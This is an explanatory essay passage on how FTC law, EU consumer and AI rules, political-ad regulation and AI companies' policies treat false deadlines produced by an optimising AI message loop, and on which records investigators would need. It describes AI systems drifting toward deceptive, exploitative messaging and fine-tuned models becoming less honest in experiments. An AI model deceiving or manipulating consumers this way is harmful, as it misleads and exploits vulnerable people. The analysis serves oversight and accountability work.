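The test is also useful for ambiguous wording, such as "Final step from your visit" in the prescription trials. If a seller's message has two meanings to reasonable consumers and one is false, the FTC holds the seller liable for the false one. But it doesn't usually pursue obvious exaggeration, or misunderstandings by a few people, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A company could therefore ask a sample of patients whether they take "final step" literally before sending the text to everyone else.

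When a seller targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. If an AI agent learned to send messages with a false deadline mainly to seriously ill people, the seller couldn't defend them by showing that healthy people ignored the deadline.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive similarly prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. The European Commission notes that consumer law doesn't require significant harm, and that under the Court of Justice's rulings even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. That could cover the pharmacy's message "We return uncollected refills to stock".

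The directive's annex also lists practices that are always unfair. One is falsely stating that a product will be available for only a very limited time, in order to get an immediate decision. The clinics might argue that nobody had that aim, but the directive's general ban on misleading practices doesn't require it.

A business can break that general ban even if it took care. In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), an Austrian travel agency had advertised exclusive access to certain hotels, but the hotels had broken their agreement without the agency's knowledge. The Court of Justice held that if a practice meets the directive's criteria for being misleading, there is no need to examine whether the business also fell short of professional diligence. The clinics would therefore gain little by showing that they did not know what their software was sending.

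### Who is liable for text a machine wrote

The American and EU tests are about what a business communicates to consumers, whoever wrote it, although the 1983 statement doesn't discuss text written by software. The clinics sent the message in their own name and took the payments, so a regulator would naturally start with them.

The 2024 Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* suggests the same conclusion, although it concerned negligence rather than advertising law. The airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds for bereavement fares. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

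Companies other than the clinics may also be responsible. Under the AI Act, the European Commission expects each company to take the measures it is best placed to take. It expects providers to build in safeguards and prohibit banned uses in their terms, and it expects their customers not to bypass those safeguards. Contracts can move the cost from one company to another, as Meta's new terms try to do with advertisers, but they don't determine which companies a regulator may pursue.

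### Political messages

Suppose a political party sends the same sentence to get supporters to a rally. Consumer law mostly wouldn't apply, because the party isn't selling anything. The AI Act's ban isn't limited to commerce, but it requires significant harm, and a wasted evening would hardly count. A false claim that people would lose their place on the electoral register would be more serious. Even then, the guidelines treat harm to society mainly as something that can add to physical, psychological or financial harm, so losing a vote may not be enough by itself.

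A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. According to the European Commission's summary, it requires political advertisements to carry a disclosure, including information about any targeting and any use of AI in that targeting. Campaigns may target people online only with personal data collected from those people and with their explicit consent. They may not use special categories of data, such as religion or health, to profile people, and they may not target anyone at least a year below the voting age.

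These limits make it harder for a loop to learn whom to mislead, but it could still learn which misleading messages work. For example, it could send different messages to randomly chosen supporters, without using any information about them, and find that a false deadline gets the most replies. The regulation governs disclosure and targeting but doesn't require the messages to be true.

Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect. Campaigns there lost access to the largest advertising systems, but a party can still text its own supporters.

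### What model providers forbid

Companies that provide language models can refuse a customer without proving significant harm in court. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies ban political campaigning and the use of its services to manipulate or deceive people or exploit their vulnerabilities. Anthropic's September 2025 policy bans fraudulent and deceptive practices and targeting voters for campaigns. Google's December 2024 policy bans misleading activities, including scams and deceptive claims about democratic processes.

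Such policies don't suit drift well, because they mainly address what customers set out to do, and the clinics asked for reminders. Their model provider might see "lose your place" among the outputs, but it wouldn't know how long the clinics hold places. A provider can more easily recognise a forbidden subject, as OpenAI did when it rejected El and Zou's election task.

The companies' safety frameworks, by contrast, set out which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what precautions it takes if a model has them. The trial version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. OpenAI's updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks three areas and leaves out persuasion.

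OpenAI explained that its Preparedness Framework covers only severe harms of a specific kind, that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", and that many of them need society-wide solutions. The blogger thezvi quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as an issue for society and regulators instead of a core risk.

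The removal makes little difference for the clinics' message, because a false deadline for a €90 health check was never likely to count as a severe harm. Fortune also reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the new framework no longer requires safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular task. This change is more relevant to message loops, because such training often made models less honest in the experiments with simulated customers and jurors.

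Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. By this it means a model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations so effectively that misuse could cause severe harm on a large scale. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 had thresholds for weapons and for AI that does AI research, but none for persuasion. Even DeepMind's threshold is far above the level of ability the clinics' loop requires, since almost any language model can write "confirm today or lose your place".

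### The records an investigator would need

A consumer regulator could act against the clinics without knowing where the sentence came from. Its origin matters for other questions, such as whether the deadline was one accident or part of a growing pattern, and whether the loop is likely to produce more like it. To answer them, an investigator would need records from before the message won.

| Record | What it could show |
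|---|---|
| Every draft, with its round, model and instructions | Whether the share of misleading drafts rose |
| Results for losing messages as well as winners | Whether misleading messages were more likely to survive |
| Each version of the lessons file | When a lesson such as "deadlines work" appeared |
| Rejected messages, with reasons | Whether reviewers had noticed the problem |
| How long the clinics held places on each date | Whether the message was false when it went out |

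Companies could easily forget the last of these, because it isn't part of the loop. If the clinics later changed their booking rules, a complete archive of messages wouldn't show which ones had been true.

Suppose an investigator finds 40 messages in use, of which 12 are false. If the clinics kept only these 40 messages, nobody could tell whether 30% of the drafts were false from the start or the share had risen from 5%. A random sample of about 40 first-round drafts would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise that large. Storing the early drafts would cost almost nothing because they are short.

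None of the rules discussed here clearly requires a business to keep all of this for ordinary marketing. The AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, and companies must keep them for at least six months. Marketing isn't on the list of high-risk uses, but systems intended to influence how people vote are, so a campaign's message loop could fall under this duty. The 2026 amendments moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Even where logs are required, they might not include a reviewer's reasons for rejecting a message.

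The political advertising regulation goes further in some respects. Firms that provide political advertising services must keep information for seven years about the advertisements, their services and the payments, and whoever targets the advertisements must record the techniques and parameters they use. For advertising in general, the EU's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms such as Facebook keep each advertisement in a public archive until a year after it last ran, along with how many people it reached. An outsider could use this to see which wordings spread. But the archive doesn't include clicks or unused drafts, and it wouldn't cover the clinics' text messages.

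Consumer law gives businesses an indirect reason to keep evidence. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities can ask a trader to prove a factual claim and may treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or inadequate. The clinics would therefore want records of how long they held places, though not necessarily of the messages that lost in testing.

Records can also be used against a company. The FTC presumes that a claim is material if the seller knew, or should have known, that it was false. Suppose a reviewer had rejected an early draft with the note "not true, we hold places for two weeks", and the loop later sent the same claim in different words. The note would show that the clinics knew the claim was false. A cautious lawyer might advise them not to write such notes, which is a good argument for making the records compulsory. But if the clinics had responded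 by blocking every invented deadline, the same note would help them show that they had taken precautions. The European Commission considers such precautions when it assesses whether a system's manipulation was incidental.
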